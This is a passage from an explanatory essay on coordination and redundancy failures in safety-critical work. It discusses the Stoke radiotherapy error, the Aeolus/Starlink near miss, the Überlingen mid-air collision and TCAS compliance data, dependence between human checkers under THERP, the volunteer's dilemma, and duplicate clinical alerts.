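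The mistake lasted nine years largely because too little radiation produces no recognisable symptoms. A patient whose tumour grew back looked like any other patient whose treatment had failed. Only about 6% of the department's patients had isocentric treatment, so the failures were also few among many correct treatments. In 1991 the hospital installed a new planning system, and its plans differed from the old ones. According to The Independent's *Physicist in cancer error is reinstated* (1992), the physicist who had made the error in 1982 found it in December 1991.

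An independent inquiry singled her out, and the hospital reinstated her in September 1992. By then it had introduced most of the inquiry's 11 recommendations. The claimants' solicitor complained that the inquiry had paid too little attention to the nine-year delay. The Independent's *pounds 2m for victims of cancer blunder* reports that 95 victims and relatives later agreed a £2 million settlement after a five-year legal battle.

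The solicitor had a point, because fairly simple checks could have exposed the error. Public Health England says the hospital lacked procedures for accepting a new planning system. Staff could have planned one treatment at 90 cm, delivered it to a detector instead of a patient, and compared the reading with the prescription. Measurements on patients would also have worked. In *Accident prevention in radiotherapy*, Holmberg (2007) notes that small detectors placed on patients have revealed systematic errors of only 1% or 2%, well below the smallest deficit in Stoke.

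In *Minimizing the Risk of Unintended Exposure from Newer Radiation Therapy Technologies*, the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) lists duplicated corrections, such as those for distance and for wedges (filters that shape the beam), among the known mistakes with planning software. The ICRP thinks that calculating each patient's dose at one point, independently of the software, would have prevented most of the major accidents. In Stoke, though, this calculation would have caught the error only if it started from the prescription. Someone who took the computer's treatment time and applied the department's usual rule would have repeated the error.

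### Which actions are safe to repeat

Software engineers call an operation idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Closing a valve is idempotent, since a closed valve stays closed when a second person turns the handle. Setting a thermostat to 20 degrees is idempotent, but turning it up by two degrees is not. Giving a dose or making a payment is not idempotent either, because each repetition adds to the total.

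An error that scales a number twice can be hard to notice because it sometimes has no effect. Multiplying by a factor *k* twice is the same as multiplying by *k*², which equals *k* only if *k* is 1 or 0. At the standard distance of 100 cm, the correction factor in Stoke was exactly 1, so applying it twice to a standard treatment would have done no harm. If the hospital had tested its new software only on standard treatments, the tests would not have revealed the error.

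Repeating some actions cancels them. Suppose one button starts a pump if it is off and stops it if it is running. If two people each press it once, the pump ends up as it was before, and anyone who looks at it afterwards will conclude that nobody did anything.

Even closing a valve is safe to repeat only if nothing has changed in between. If one worker closes it, a second opens it to drain a pipe, and a third closes it again because that step is on the checklist, the third has undone the second's work. In Bolton's taxonomy, this would be a jump backward, and it can do harm even though closing a valve is idempotent.

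Designers can sometimes make a risky action safe to repeat. A payment program can attach a unique number to each request, so a bank that receives the same number twice pays only once. The program can then try again whenever it gets no reply. This helps anything that may lose track of what it has already done, including AI agents that repeat steps. The hospital could have done something similar by telling technologists to "set the time to the value in the table for this distance" rather than "multiply the time by the factor". A technologist would then have replaced the computer's 81 seconds with the same value.

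There is no such trick for a dose of medicine or radiation once it is in the body. Staff have to know whether the patient has already had it, and they rely on records that can be incomplete, as with the carers' unticked box. The ICRP warns that an electronic chart may miss a radiotherapy session, for example when the machine fails or staff treat the patient on another machine, and that staff may then repeat the session. Many electronic charting systems warn staff when the total dose exceeds the prescription, but they calculate that total from their own records, so a missing session makes the total too low and the warning too late.

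### Why more diligence does not help

Suppose two people share a task that must be done exactly once, and neither can see what the other does. Each does it with probability *q*, independently of the other. The chance that neither does it is (1 − *q*)², and the chance that both do it is *q*².

| Each person's chance of acting | Nobody acts | Both act | Exactly one acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 1% | 18% |
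| 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 90% | 1% | 81% | 18% |
| 99% | 0.01% | 98.01% | 1.98% |

The total chance of failure is

(1 − *q*)² + *q*² = ½ + 2(*q* − ½)².

The squared term cannot be negative, so the chance of failure is always at least 50%. The two people reach that minimum if each tosses a coin to decide whether to act. If a manager responds to omissions by urging both to be more conscientious, and *q* rises from 50% to 90%, omissions fall from 25% to 1% but duplications rise from 25% to 81%.

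Duplication does no harm if the action is idempotent. Then only the second column of the table counts as failure, and two conscientious people who each act 90% of the time both fail to act only 1% of the time. Duplication also matters less if it is merely a nuisance. If an omission does harm *S* and a duplication does harm *D*, the expected harm is lowest when each person acts with probability *q* = *S*/(*S* + *D*). When an omission is 99 times as harmful as a duplication, each person should act 99% of the time and accept that they will duplicate the task 98% of the time.

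Adding people makes it less likely that exactly one person will act. If *n* people decide independently, the best choice is for each to act with probability 1/*n*, and the chance that exactly one acts is then (1 − 1/*n*) raised to the power *n* − 1. That chance is 50% for two people and 44% for three, and it falls towards 37% as the group grows.

Colleagues usually coordinate by learning each other's habits, looking around and asking. The calculation applies when they can do none of these things. Two equally diligent people then fail because they are interchangeable. If one always acts and the other never does, the task is always done exactly once. A rule that assigns the task to one of them doesn't have to work perfectly. If the assigned person acts 95% of the time and the other wrongly steps in 5% of the time, exactly one of them acts 90.5% of the time.

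Taking turns works even better when the parties can see the result. If the first person acts with probability 90%, and the second looks and acts with probability 90% only if the first has not, they fail only when both neglect the task. That happens 1% of the time, compared with an 82% failure rate when two equally diligent people act without looking.

This depends on the second person seeing correctly what the first has done. If they rely on a message instead and it gets lost, they may repeat an action, as with the carers' chart, or omit a necessary one, as at Boeing's factory, depending on what they do by default. Designers should choose the default that leads to the less harmful error, which is different for a payment than for a fire alarm.

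### Which satellite moves

Satellite operators face this problem whenever two working satellites are heading for the same point. If one of the objects is a dead satellite or a fragment, only one operator can steer, so nobody has to agree on who moves. But large constellations, with hundreds or thousands of satellites each, are making encounters between two steerable satellites more common, as the European Space Agency (ESA) explains in *Predicted near miss between Aeolus and Starlink 44* (2019).

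When two operators both move their satellites to avoid a collision, sometimes the only harm is wasted fuel. If one satellite climbs and the other descends, they pass further apart than they needed to. But if both climb by 300 metres, the gap between them stays the same, and each operator has left a course that the other was relying on. Uncoordinated moves are dangerous for the same reason as conflicting orders to pilots.

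In September 2019, ESA's Earth-observation satellite Aeolus came close to one of SpaceX's Starlink internet satellites. *SOS SOS SOS* (2019), by the European Union's diplomatic service, gives a timeline. The US Air Force had warned that the two could collide at 11.02 Universal Time on Monday 2 September. ESA contacted the Starlink team on Wednesday 28 August, but the team did not plan to take action. By Thursday evening the probability had passed 1 in 10,000, the level at which ESA moves a satellite. ESA decided on Sunday to move Aeolus and fired its thrusters from 10.14 on Monday, 48 minutes before the predicted encounter.

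In a statement published by ROOM (2019), SpaceX describes Wednesday's exchange differently. The collision probability was then about 1 in 50,000, and SpaceX says both operators decided no manoeuvre was necessary. The estimate later rose to 1.69 in 1,000, or about 1 in 590. ESA wrote again, but a bug in SpaceX's paging system prevented the on-call Starlink operator from seeing the message.

These accounts are compatible, because "We do not plan to move" can be a judgement about Wednesday's probability or a decision about who will move if things get worse. Either way, it gave ESA good reason to think Aeolus would have to move, which broke the symmetry between the two operators. But it was a fragile basis for a manoeuvre five days later. If the Starlink operator had seen the new probability but not ESA's plans, it might sensibly have moved its satellite as well. ESA responded by calling for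 automated systems to replace "archaic" email exchanges between operators, according to *ESA Urges Automated Satellite Collision Avoidance Systems After Aeolus/Starlink Maneuver*.

Ships have long had right-of-way rules. When the paths of two motor vessels cross, the one that sees the other on its right gives way, and the other keeps its course. Both crews can work out their roles without talking to each other. Satellites have no enforceable international equivalent, and in 2026 the law firm CMS called for one that would require operators to coordinate manoeuvres. Agreeing on it would be hard, partly because operators differ in how much risk they accept. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), a research institute, notes that China and the United States viewed the same close encounter differently.

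In the meantime, operators make their own arrangements. NASA and SpaceX signed an agreement in March 2021 that defines their responsibilities and procedures for avoiding collisions, according to SatNews' *NASA, SpaceX Sign Joint Spaceflight Safety Agreement* (2021). SpaceX usually moves its own satellite when another operator shares its planned path with the company.

SpaceX (2026) reported to the US communications regulator that its satellites made 207,152 manoeuvres between December 2025 and May 2026, more than a thousand a day. It said other operators' satellites moved out of the way of SpaceX's fewer than 20 times, not counting moves under agreements that divide the duty. These are the company's own figures, and the same report urges the regulator to make SpaceX's competitors report theirs.

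SpaceX now moves a satellite when the probability of a collision exceeds 3 in 10 million, whereas the usual industry threshold is 1 in 10,000. Wednesday's estimate for Aeolus was about 70 times SpaceX's current threshold, so under today's policy the Starlink satellite would probably have moved before ESA had to decide. The difference in thresholds acts as an informal right-of-way rule, because the more cautious operator nearly always moves first. If a second large operator adopted SpaceX's threshold, the two fleets would be as interchangeable as the two people in the table and would need an explicit rule instead.

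SpaceX uses a method it calls time-domain deconfliction for satellites passing through the altitudes where its own fleet operates. The visiting satellite's operator has the duty to move it while the encounter is still a long way off, and the duty passes to SpaceX as the time of closest approach nears. If the visitor does nothing or moves too little, SpaceX can still act. The operators don't have to discuss every encounter, because one acts and the other checks. The rules for ships contain a similar arrangement, since the vessel with right of way may act if the other fails to.

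Satellite operators need to know where each other's satellites are going. SpaceX complains that many operators publish poor predicted paths or none at all, or leave out their contact details, and that Chinese and Russian operators often share neither. According to SpaceX's account, reported by the space journalist Leonard David, a Starlink satellite was due to pass about nine kilometres from another company's satellite in late 2025. The other operator was not sharing its plans, and its satellite manoeuvred five hours before the pass, turning a safe pass into a close call.

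SpaceX has since built a system called Stargaze, which uses the navigation cameras on its satellites to track other objects. Starlink says Stargaze can report a possible collision within minutes, compared with several hours for existing services. SpaceX opened it to outside operators free of charge on 25 August 2026, according to SatNews' *SpaceX Expands ‘Stargaze’ Free Space Safety Service for Commercial Satellite Operators* (2026). Faster tracking shortens the time one operator is unaware of the other's move, but it can't reveal a move that an operator has planned and not yet made.

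Satellite operators need a way to claim the duty of moving in advance. NASA and SpaceX tested one with Starling, a group of small NASA satellites. Operators submit their planned paths to a shared screening service, which warns them of possible collisions and lets one of them accept responsibility for moving. In the test, Starling accepted responsibility, planned and carried out the manoeuvre itself, and avoided a close approach to a Starlink satellite. When SpaceX can't reach the other operator at all, it assumes the duty is its own and moves its satellite.

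## When the design assumes that people obey and report

Satellite operators have no equivalent of the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) on airliners, which automatically decides within seconds which of two aircraft climbs and which descends. But TCAS normally only issues the orders, and the pilots have to carry them out. On 1 July 2002 two aircraft with working TCAS units collided near Überlingen in southern Germany. One crew had obeyed TCAS, while the other had obeyed an air traffic controller who told them to do the opposite of what TCAS ordered. All 71 people on board died, 69 in a Tupolev Tu-154 and two in a Boeing 757 carrying cargo.

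### How TCAS pairs its orders

Germany's air accident investigation bureau, the BFU, describes TCAS in its *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004). TCAS needs no equipment on the ground. Each unit sends radio signals to the transponders of nearby aircraft, which reply with their altitude, and recalculates the time until the closest approach every second. At cruising height, it announces "traffic, traffic" when 48 seconds remain, so that the pilots look for the other aircraft. At 35 seconds, it issues an order, called a resolution advisory.

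If both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend". The units assign these directions so that the flight paths don't cross. The Tupolev was about 50 feet higher than the Boeing, so its crew got the order to climb.

TCAS assumes that pilots react within five seconds and then climb or descend at 1,500 feet a minute, or 25 feet a second. They need about three more seconds to reach that rate smoothly, so in the 30 seconds left after their reaction the aircraft moves as far as it would in 28.5 seconds at the full rate:

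25 × 28.5 ≈ 710 feet.

For two aircraft that start 50 feet apart, the gap when they meet depends on both crews.

| Higher aircraft, told to climb | Lower aircraft, told to descend | Approximate vertical gap |
|---|---|---|
| Climbs | Descends | 1,470 feet |
| Stays level | Descends | 760 feet |
| Descends | Stays level | 660 feet |
| Descends | Descends | 50 feet |

If one crew ignores its order, the gap between the two aircraft is roughly half what it would be if both crews obeyed. If one crew obeys and the other does the opposite of its order, almost no gap is left. Specialists at Eurocontrol, the European air traffic management organisation, simulated the Überlingen encounter and found that the orders would have separated the aircraft safely if both crews had followed them accurately.

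### The opposite instruction

Controllers in Zurich managed that part of German airspace. Both aircraft were at 36,000 feet, on paths that crossed at right angles. The only controller in the room was working two screens and two radio frequencies, and he was giving most of his attention to a late Airbus approaching Friedrichshafen. He noticed the conflict about a minute too late to keep the aircraft the required distance apart, and told the Tupolev to descend to 35,000 feet.

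| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS announces "traffic, traffic" in both cockpits |
| 43 | The controller starts telling the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | The Tupolev's pilot begins the descent; TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction, and the Tupolev's crew acknowledge it |
| 22 | TCAS orders the Boeing to descend faster |
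| 13 | The Boeing's crew report a "TCAS descent", which the controller does not hear |
| 8 | TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

In the Tupolev, a copilot with no duties on that flight pointed out that TCAS was telling them to climb. The captain replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller had heard no acknowledgement, so he repeated his instruction to descend, which ended the discussion. He also told the crew that there was traffic on their right at 36,000 feet, but the Boeing was on their left and already descending.

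The controller did not know about either TCAS order. His radar picture refreshed every 12 seconds and did not clearly show the Boeing's descent until eight seconds before the collision. By then he had seen the Tupolev start descending, considered the problem solved and turned back to the Airbus.

This was an overlap, in which TCAS and the controller each determined which aircraft should move. Either plan could have worked alone. The controller's plan was for the Tupolev to descend and the Boeing to stay level, which corresponds to the third row of the first table. The BFU concluded that his instruction, though late, would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not intervened.

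### What the crews had to report

The design relied on crews to keep the controller informed by radio. Under International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) rules, a crew that left its assigned altitude to follow TCAS had to tell the controller as soon as practicable. The controller then had to stop directing that aircraft until the crew reported that it was returning to its assigned path.

The Boeing's crew made this report 23 seconds after their order. The copilot had just left his seat to go to the lavatory, so the captain was flying alone, and the controller was using the frequency to talk to the Tupolev's crew. When the frequency was free, both Boeing pilots began speaking at once, which garbled the start of the message. During the rest of the message, the Airbus's crew called on the controller's other frequency.

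The rules also ended the controller's responsibility for separating the two aircraft as soon as one of them left its assigned altitude to follow TCAS, even if nobody had told him. He became responsible again only after acknowledging a report from the crew. For about 20 seconds, nobody had told him that he was formally no longer responsible, and in that time he repeated his instruction to the Tupolev.

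The rule required a report only from pilots who departed from a controller's instruction in order to obey TCAS, and the Tupolev's crew had followed the controller instead. ICAO had no standard phrase for their situation because the design assumed that crews would follow TCAS. The assumption that crews would report therefore depended on the assumption that they would obey. If the Tupolev's crew had said "TCAS is telling us to climb", the controller would have had nearly half a minute to reconsider.

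The written guidance did not make clear which order the crew should obey. ICAO's procedures left pilots free to use their "best judgement and full authority". The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a backup to air traffic control. The Tupolev's manual ranked keeping a lookout and correctly following the controller's instructions as the most important protection against collisions, but it also prohibited any manoeuvre opposite to a TCAS order.

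### The backups that were missing

Zurich normally had several other defences. A second controller was on duty but had gone to rest in a lounge. Management knew that controllers there had done this on quiet nights for years.

Technicians were reorganising the centre's airspace sectors that night. Their work disabled a visual alert that would have warned the controller about two and a half minutes before the collision. He did not realise the alert was off, and nothing on the screen indicated it, so the lack of a warning seemed to mean that there was no conflict. A separate audible alert sounded 32 seconds before the collision, but nobody in the room noticed it.

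The technicians had also switched off the direct telephone lines to neighbouring control centres, and the backup telephone system had a fault. A controller in Karlsruhe got an alarm about the two aircraft more than two minutes before they collided. He and his colleagues tried 11 times to reach Zurich. Zurich's manual required someone to warn the neighbouring centres that the lines were off, but it did not assign the task to anyone, and nobody warned them. The lines came back 55 seconds before the collision. The Zurich controller didn't answer the calls that followed, very probably because nobody had told him the telephones were working again.

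A manager assigned to support the controller was standing nearby, but the controller did not know that this was the manager's job. Sommerville's list of defects does not cover cases where the person with a duty knows about it but the person who needs the help does not.

### The tacit agreement behind joint work

People who work together usually rely on an agreement, often tacit, to support coordination and keep it from breaking down. Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004), in *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*, call it the Basic Compact. The parties agree to align their goals to some degree. They also share the work of building and repairing their "common ground", the relevant knowledge, beliefs and assumptions they have in common, so that each can predict what the others will do.

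At Überlingen everyone had the same goal, but their predictions were wrong. The controller expected the Boeing to stay level. A system that gives the two aircraft opposite orders had told the Boeing's crew to descend, so they had no reason to expect the Tupolev to descend too. The Tupolev's captain trusted the controller's picture of the traffic, which was out of date.

The copilot's remark about TCAS was an attempt to clear up the misunderstanding, but nobody outside the cockpit heard it. TCAS could not help, because it has no way to receive a controller's instructions or find out why a crew is not climbing. As the conflict continued, it could only issue stronger instructions for the same manoeuvre, and when the Boeing's crew complied by descending faster, the difference in altitude between the aircraft shrank.

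### Changes since the accident

Three months after the collision, the BFU asked ICAO to require pilots to follow a TCAS order whatever a controller says before, during or after it. According to a summary by OPSGROUP, an association for people in flight operations, pilots must now comply unless the aircraft faces a greater danger, such as terrain or a stall. The rule settles which instruction a pilot in the Tupolev captain's position should follow, but it gives the controller no information about what TCAS has ordered.

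Engineers have also changed the logic that reverses an order. The version of TCAS on both aircraft could tell the crews to swap directions, but only if the aircraft had passed each other in altitude by at least 100 feet. The Boeing and the Tupolev descended almost together, so they never met this condition. In Eurocontrol's simulation, a modification that existed before the accident, CP 112, would have triggered a reversal. The aircraft would have missed each other if the Boeing's crew had followed the new order. European rules now require TCAS version 7.1, which includes a developed form of this change.

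Reversal protects against one crew's disobedience by relying more heavily on the other crew to obey. Those pilots are already descending as instructed and must accept within seconds that they should now climb.

According to 50skyshades' *Risks from in flight pilot error persist*, Airbus equipped its A380 and A350 to fly collision-avoidance manoeuvres automatically, partly because it feared that pilots would react slowly or wrongly. Pritchett and Fleming (2013), in *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, found that automatic responses increased full compliance overall but greatly reduced compliance with crossing climbs, in which an aircraft has to climb through the other aircraft's altitude.

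The BFU also recommended sending TCAS orders to controllers. The Zurich screen refreshed every 12 seconds, so the orders might have appeared three seconds before the controller repeated his instruction. If they had missed that refresh, they would have appeared nine seconds after he repeated it, with 20 seconds left before the collision. Even a fast display would show only what TCAS had ordered, and a controller who saw "climb" could wrongly assume that the crew was climbing. The Boeing's crew had reason to make the same mistake.

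### How often pilots comply

The most detailed recent measurements come from a Eurocontrol study, *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022). It covers 12 months of radar data and more than nine million flight hours in the busiest part of European airspace. Aircraft transponders now send TCAS orders to ground radar, so Michalski and Drozdowski could compare each order with what the aircraft did next. They found 1,176 initial orders that lasted at least eight seconds and could assess 1,032 of them.

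They measured compliance in two ways. Method A checks whether the aircraft has reached the required vertical speed eight seconds after the order. Method B allows for a five-second reaction and the normal limit on acceleration, so a crew that has responded properly but is still changing direction counts as compliant. The last column of the table combines the Method B counts for orders to climb or descend, the kind that TCAS gave at Überlingen.

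| Response after eight seconds | Method A, all orders | Method B, all orders | Method B, climb or descend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% | 31% |
| Too weak | 24% | 31% | 39% |
| No response | Included in "too weak" | 9% | 23% |
| Opposite | 34% | 1% | 3% |
| Excessive | 4% | 4% | 3% |
| Number of orders | 1,032 | 894 | 270 |

The 34% figure has circulated widely, and IFATCA, the international federation of air traffic controllers' associations, cites it as the share of cases in which pilots manoeuvred in the opposite direction. But 315 of the 348 cases behind that figure were responses to "level off", an order that TCAS typically gives to an aircraft climbing or descending fast towards its assigned altitude. Eight seconds after the order, many of these aircraft were still reducing their rate of climb or descent, and they count as opposing the order under Method A. Under Method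 B, only one response in a hundred was opposite.

The figures for climb and descend orders are less publicised and more worrying. Crews followed fewer than a third of these orders correctly and made no detectable response to almost a quarter. In 38 cases the aircraft was flying level when the order came, as both aircraft were at Überlingen. Two of those crews followed the order correctly and 24 showed no response. The radar system updated only every four seconds, so some prompt responses may look late. That delay is unlikely to explain all the failures, because crews often didn't reach the required climb or descent rate even when the order lasted 16 seconds. But the long orders probably overrepresent crews who responded poorly, since a conflict lasts longer when nobody resolves it.

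Crews' compliance seems to have affected how close the aircraft came. Among encounters in which the aircraft passed within a nautical mile of each other horizontally, the vertical gap averaged about 460 feet in the seven where crews followed an order to climb or descend, 280 feet in the 26 where they did not respond, and about 100 feet in the two where they did the opposite. The smallest gap was 24 feet, after a crew did not respond to an order to climb. The samples are small, but the pattern is consistent with the geometry.

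TCAS issued only five reversals that lasted eight seconds or more as the second order in an encounter. By Method A, crews followed two correctly, overdid one, responded too weakly to one and opposed one. Five cases are too few to give a rate, but they show that designers cannot assume that crews will obey a reversed order either.

Newer figures may come from the airlines. Their trade association, IATA, planned to add Method B measures to its shared safety dashboard in 2025, using data from aircraft recorders.

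### Whether training is enough

People usually respond to such figures by calling for more training, and the Überlingen accident gives some support for this. The Boeing's pilots had practised TCAS manoeuvres in a simulator, and they reacted correctly. The Tupolev's pilots had passed a course but had never practised in a simulator or, according to their airline, received a real TCAS order. Pritchett and Fleming also found their training programme effective.

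Yet most pilots who fail to comply have had training. In the *TCAS RA Survey*, only about 5% of those involved in events where a crew did not follow an order said they had gone five years without any TCAS training. Training may have prevented many other failures, but giving a course to the few who have missed one would leave most of the problem in place. Better courses might do more, since pilots practise the harder crossing manoeuvres only about 30% of the time.

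Airline crews did better than others in Michalski and Drozdowski's data. By Method B, they followed 59% of orders, compared with 40% for business aircraft crews. Even if new training halved the airlines' failures, their crews would still respond incorrectly to about one order in five. Like makers of automated cars who count on a driver to take over, the designers of TCAS depend on a fast, correct response to an event that people rarely meet. They should therefore plan for crews that do not respond, as they do with reversal logic and automatic manoeuvres.

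### When a pilot should disobey

Some people conclude instead that pilots should be free to overrule TCAS because it may be wrong. TCAS cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder, and it cannot give an avoidance order against one that does not transmit its altitude. The exceptions for terrain and stalls exist because the crew may know of a danger that TCAS has not taken into account.

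A crew that disobeys TCAS on a guess about the other aircraft will usually reduce separation for no benefit. Disobedience would, however, have saved the Boeing's pilots at Überlingen, who did what TCAS told them and died. If they had stayed at 36,000 feet, the Tupolev would have passed beneath them, but they had no way of knowing that.

The Tupolev's captain had a better reason to disobey. A controller with radar had seen the conflict and given him a clear instruction, and the BFU found it understandable that he thought his decision was correct. But the controller's radar picture could be up to 12 seconds old, whereas TCAS recalculated every second. The crew had seen the Boeing's lights almost a minute before the collision, but in the dark they could not reliably estimate its altitude or path. Even by day, pilots may watch the wrong aircraft. FlightGlobal reports a warning from the pilots'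 association IFALPA that the aircraft visible from the cockpit may not be the one on the TCAS display.

Pilots can be free to refuse an order without being free to do the opposite. Under German guidance in 2002, a pilot who decided not to follow TCAS should never manoeuvre against it. In the example with a 50-foot starting difference, the gap still grows to about 760 feet if one crew stays level while the other obeys. IFALPA wants crews to tell controllers when they are following an order. A crew that refuses one has even more reason to do so, because the other pilots may be relying on a manoeuvre that isn't coming.

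## Why two checkers can be weaker than expected

When one person's attention is not reliable enough, designers often add a second person. Air Canada had both pilots and maintenance staff calculate the fuel after the Gimli accident, and Zurich's control centre put two controllers on the night shift. Engineers call this redundancy, which means giving the same check or task to more than one party so that one can catch what another misses.

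Adding a second inspector works very well in the ideal case, where both are equally good and work independently. If each catches 70% of faults, the second misses 30% of the 30% that the first missed, or 9% of the total, so the pair catches 91%. A third such inspector would raise this to 97.3%. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, gives these figures and warns that people who duplicate each other's work are rarely independent.

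Two inspectors are independent if the second is no more likely to miss a fault when the first has missed it. Dependence is the degree to which one party's failure makes another's more likely. It can arise between people who never meet, because some faults are hard for everyone to see. Suppose that half of all faults are easy, so each inspector catches 95% of them, and half are hard, so each catches only 45%. Each inspector still catches 70% overall. But both miss an easy fault 0.25% of the time and a hard one about 30% of the time, so the pair catches 85% of faults, not 91%. In general, the chance that both miss a fault is

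(average miss rate)² + (variance of the miss rate between faults),

which here is 0.09 + 0.0625. The second term disappears only if every fault is equally hard. It grows when the checkers have the same training or the same blind spots, as AI reviewers built on similar models may.

### How engineers allow for dependence

The best-known method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), comes from the nuclear industry. Swain and Guttmann set it out in a draft *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (1980). THERP has five levels of dependence, each with a formula for the chance that the second person fails given that the first has failed. In these formulas, *p* is the chance that the second person fails when working alone.

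| Dependence | Second person's chance of failure after the first fails | If *p* = 0.01 | If *p* = 0.30 | Share of faults a pair of 70% checkers catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *p* | 0.01 | 0.30 | 91% |
| Low | (1 + 19*p*)/20 | 0.06 | 0.335 | 90% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*p*)/7 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 88% |
| High | (1 + *p*)/2 | 0.505 | 0.65 | 80.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 1 | 70% |

Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, show that all five are versions of one formula,

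*a* + (1 − *a*) × *p*,

where *a* is 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 or 1. One way to read it is that the second person simply repeats the first one's failure with probability *a*, and otherwise performs as if alone.

Dependence between two checkers raises their joint failure rate by the largest factor when both are good. If two people each fail 1% of the time and are independent, both fail once in 10,000 cases. Low dependence raises that to about six times in 10,000, and high dependence to about 50. For two inspectors who each catch 70% of faults, low dependence reduces the share they catch together by only one percentage point. An organisation that hires excellent checkers and multiplies their failure rates together can therefore badly underestimate how often both will fail.

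The analyst has to choose the level of dependence. Swain and Guttmann advise assuming more dependence when two actions are close together in time and space, when the tasks are closely related, and when the people are alike in status, training and responsibility. They illustrate the levels with a tax return. A firm that prepares the return from a client's false but believable expense records depends on the client completely and won't catch the error. If the client and the firm each prepare the return separately, their arithmetic errors are independent. Someone who checks a column of figures by adding it downwards again will probably repeat any mistake. Adding it upwards is better, but the same person may still misread an unclear 3 as an 8 both times. Waiting a day before rechecking makes the arithmetic nearly independent, but it does little for an ambiguous instruction on the form, which the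 person is likely to misread the same way.

Separate components can also fail together because one person set them up. In another of Swain and Guttmann's examples, a technician calibrates three settings one after another with the same test equipment. If each calibration had an independent 1% chance of error, all three would be wrong one time in a million. But the technician may connect the equipment wrongly, which would make the first setting wrong for certain. Swain and Guttmann put the chance of this at 1% too. They estimate a 10% chance that he won't become suspicious when the second setting also seems to need changing, and they assume that he will then accept the third change as well. With these figures, all three settings are wrong one time in a thousand.

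These numbers are judgements. Swain and Guttmann tried other scales for the middle levels, rejected them because the results looked unrealistic, and called the published values interim. According to Yang and Park, analysts have used those values unchanged for more than four decades. Yang and Park estimated *a* from the errors of student operators on a reactor simulator. Their estimates for eight pairs of actions ranged from 20% to 100%. Each estimate rests on 12 to 16 students and one or two double failures, and the sample leaves out pairs with no double failures. The data also concern one person's successive actions, not two people checking each other. In 2021 the American nuclear regulator, the NRC, published a different model, based on how a first failure changes the context of later actions.

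Analysts can reasonably use THERP to see how much an assumption of independence matters, but its output is not a measured failure rate.

Swain and Guttmann also estimated that a checker misses someone else's error 10% of the time in a routine check with a written list, 20% without one, and 1% when taking measurements or doing something similarly active. They had no data from nuclear plants, so they extrapolated from factory inspectors, who found between 30% and 90% of defects, and from their own experience of weapons production. They assumed that a second checker of the same routine work would miss an error 50% of the time. They counted no benefit from a third, who would expect to find nothing wrong and might see the job as make-work.

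Swain and Guttmann cite an experiment in which experienced electronics inspectors found 45% of defects on the first inspection and about 15% more on each of the next two. If the second inspection had caught 45% of the remaining defects, it would have added about 25%. After the sixth inspection, the inspectors found essentially nothing new. Swain and Guttmann expected repeated checks in ordinary work to do worse, because the inspectors knew that this was an experiment and took it as a challenge.

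### When each person can leave it to the other

People may also do less because they know someone else could act. This isn't necessarily laziness. Suppose *N* people each see a task that only one of them has to do, such as reporting a fault. Whoever acts loses *c*, and everyone gains *b*, which is larger than *c*, if at least one person acts. They can't talk to each other, and nobody has said whose job it is. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma.

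Let *x* be the chance that any one person does nothing. Someone who acts gets *b* − *c* for certain. Someone who does nothing gets *b* unless the other *N* − 1 people also do nothing, which is worth *b* × (1 − *x*^(*N* − 1)) on average. If acting were clearly better, everyone would act, and then each person would do better by leaving it to the others. If doing nothing were clearly better, nobody would act, and then each would do better by acting. When everyone behaves alike, the situation is stable only if the two choices are worth the same:

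*b* − *c* = *b* × (1 − *x*^(*N* − 1)), and so *x*^(*N* − 1) = *c*/*b*.

The chance that nobody acts is *x*^*N*, which equals

(*c*/*b*)^(*N*/(*N* − 1)).

A person alone always acts, because the benefit *b* is larger than the cost of acting *c*. The table shows what happens when *c* is a tenth of *b*.

| People who could act | Chance that each acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0 |
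| 2 | 90% | 0.01 |
| 3 | 68% | 0.032 |
| 10 | 23% | 0.077 |

Adding people raises the chance that the task goes undone, up to a limit of *c*/*b*, or 10%. Sharing a duty may also reduce what each person loses if the task goes undone, because they share the blame. If two people each feel only half the benefit, *c*/*b* rises from 10% to 20%, and the chance that neither acts rises from 1% to 4%.

The model leaves out a good deal. In it, a person acting alone never forgets. Real people do forget, which is why a second person is usually added. The people in the model are also interchangeable, so naming an owner solves the problem, as it does when two people might duplicate a task. But the others then stop being a backup unless they have a separate duty to check on the owner.

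### Two doctors and one alert

A study at the Houston hospital whose software misdirected stool-test results shows what happens when two doctors receive the same warning. In *Timely Follow-Up of Abnormal Diagnostic Imaging Test Results in an Outpatient Setting* (2009), Singh, Thomas and colleagues followed 1,196 electronic alerts about seriously abnormal scans and X-rays. The alert normally went to the doctor who had ordered the test. If that was a trainee, a specialist or someone standing in for the patient's regular doctor, the software also alerted the regular doctor as a safeguard.

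The researchers counted an alert as acknowledged if either recipient opened it within two weeks, and as followed up if either took action within four weeks, so two recipients should do much better than one. If each independently ignored 12% of alerts, the rate for alerts sent to one recipient, 1.4% would be ignored by both.

| | One recipient | Two recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Number of alerts | 589 | 607 |
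| Nobody opened the alert | 12.0% | 24.0% |
| Nobody followed up in time | 6.6% | 8.7% |

Singh and colleagues found that alerting two doctors was associated with roughly double the odds that an alert would go unacknowledged (odds ratio 2.02) and that the result would not be followed up in time (1.99), after adjusting for the type of doctor, the specialty, the kind of scan and other factors. They suggest that each doctor may have assumed the other was dealing with the result. When they telephoned doctors about results that nobody seemed to have acted on, seven volunteered that it was someone else's responsibility.

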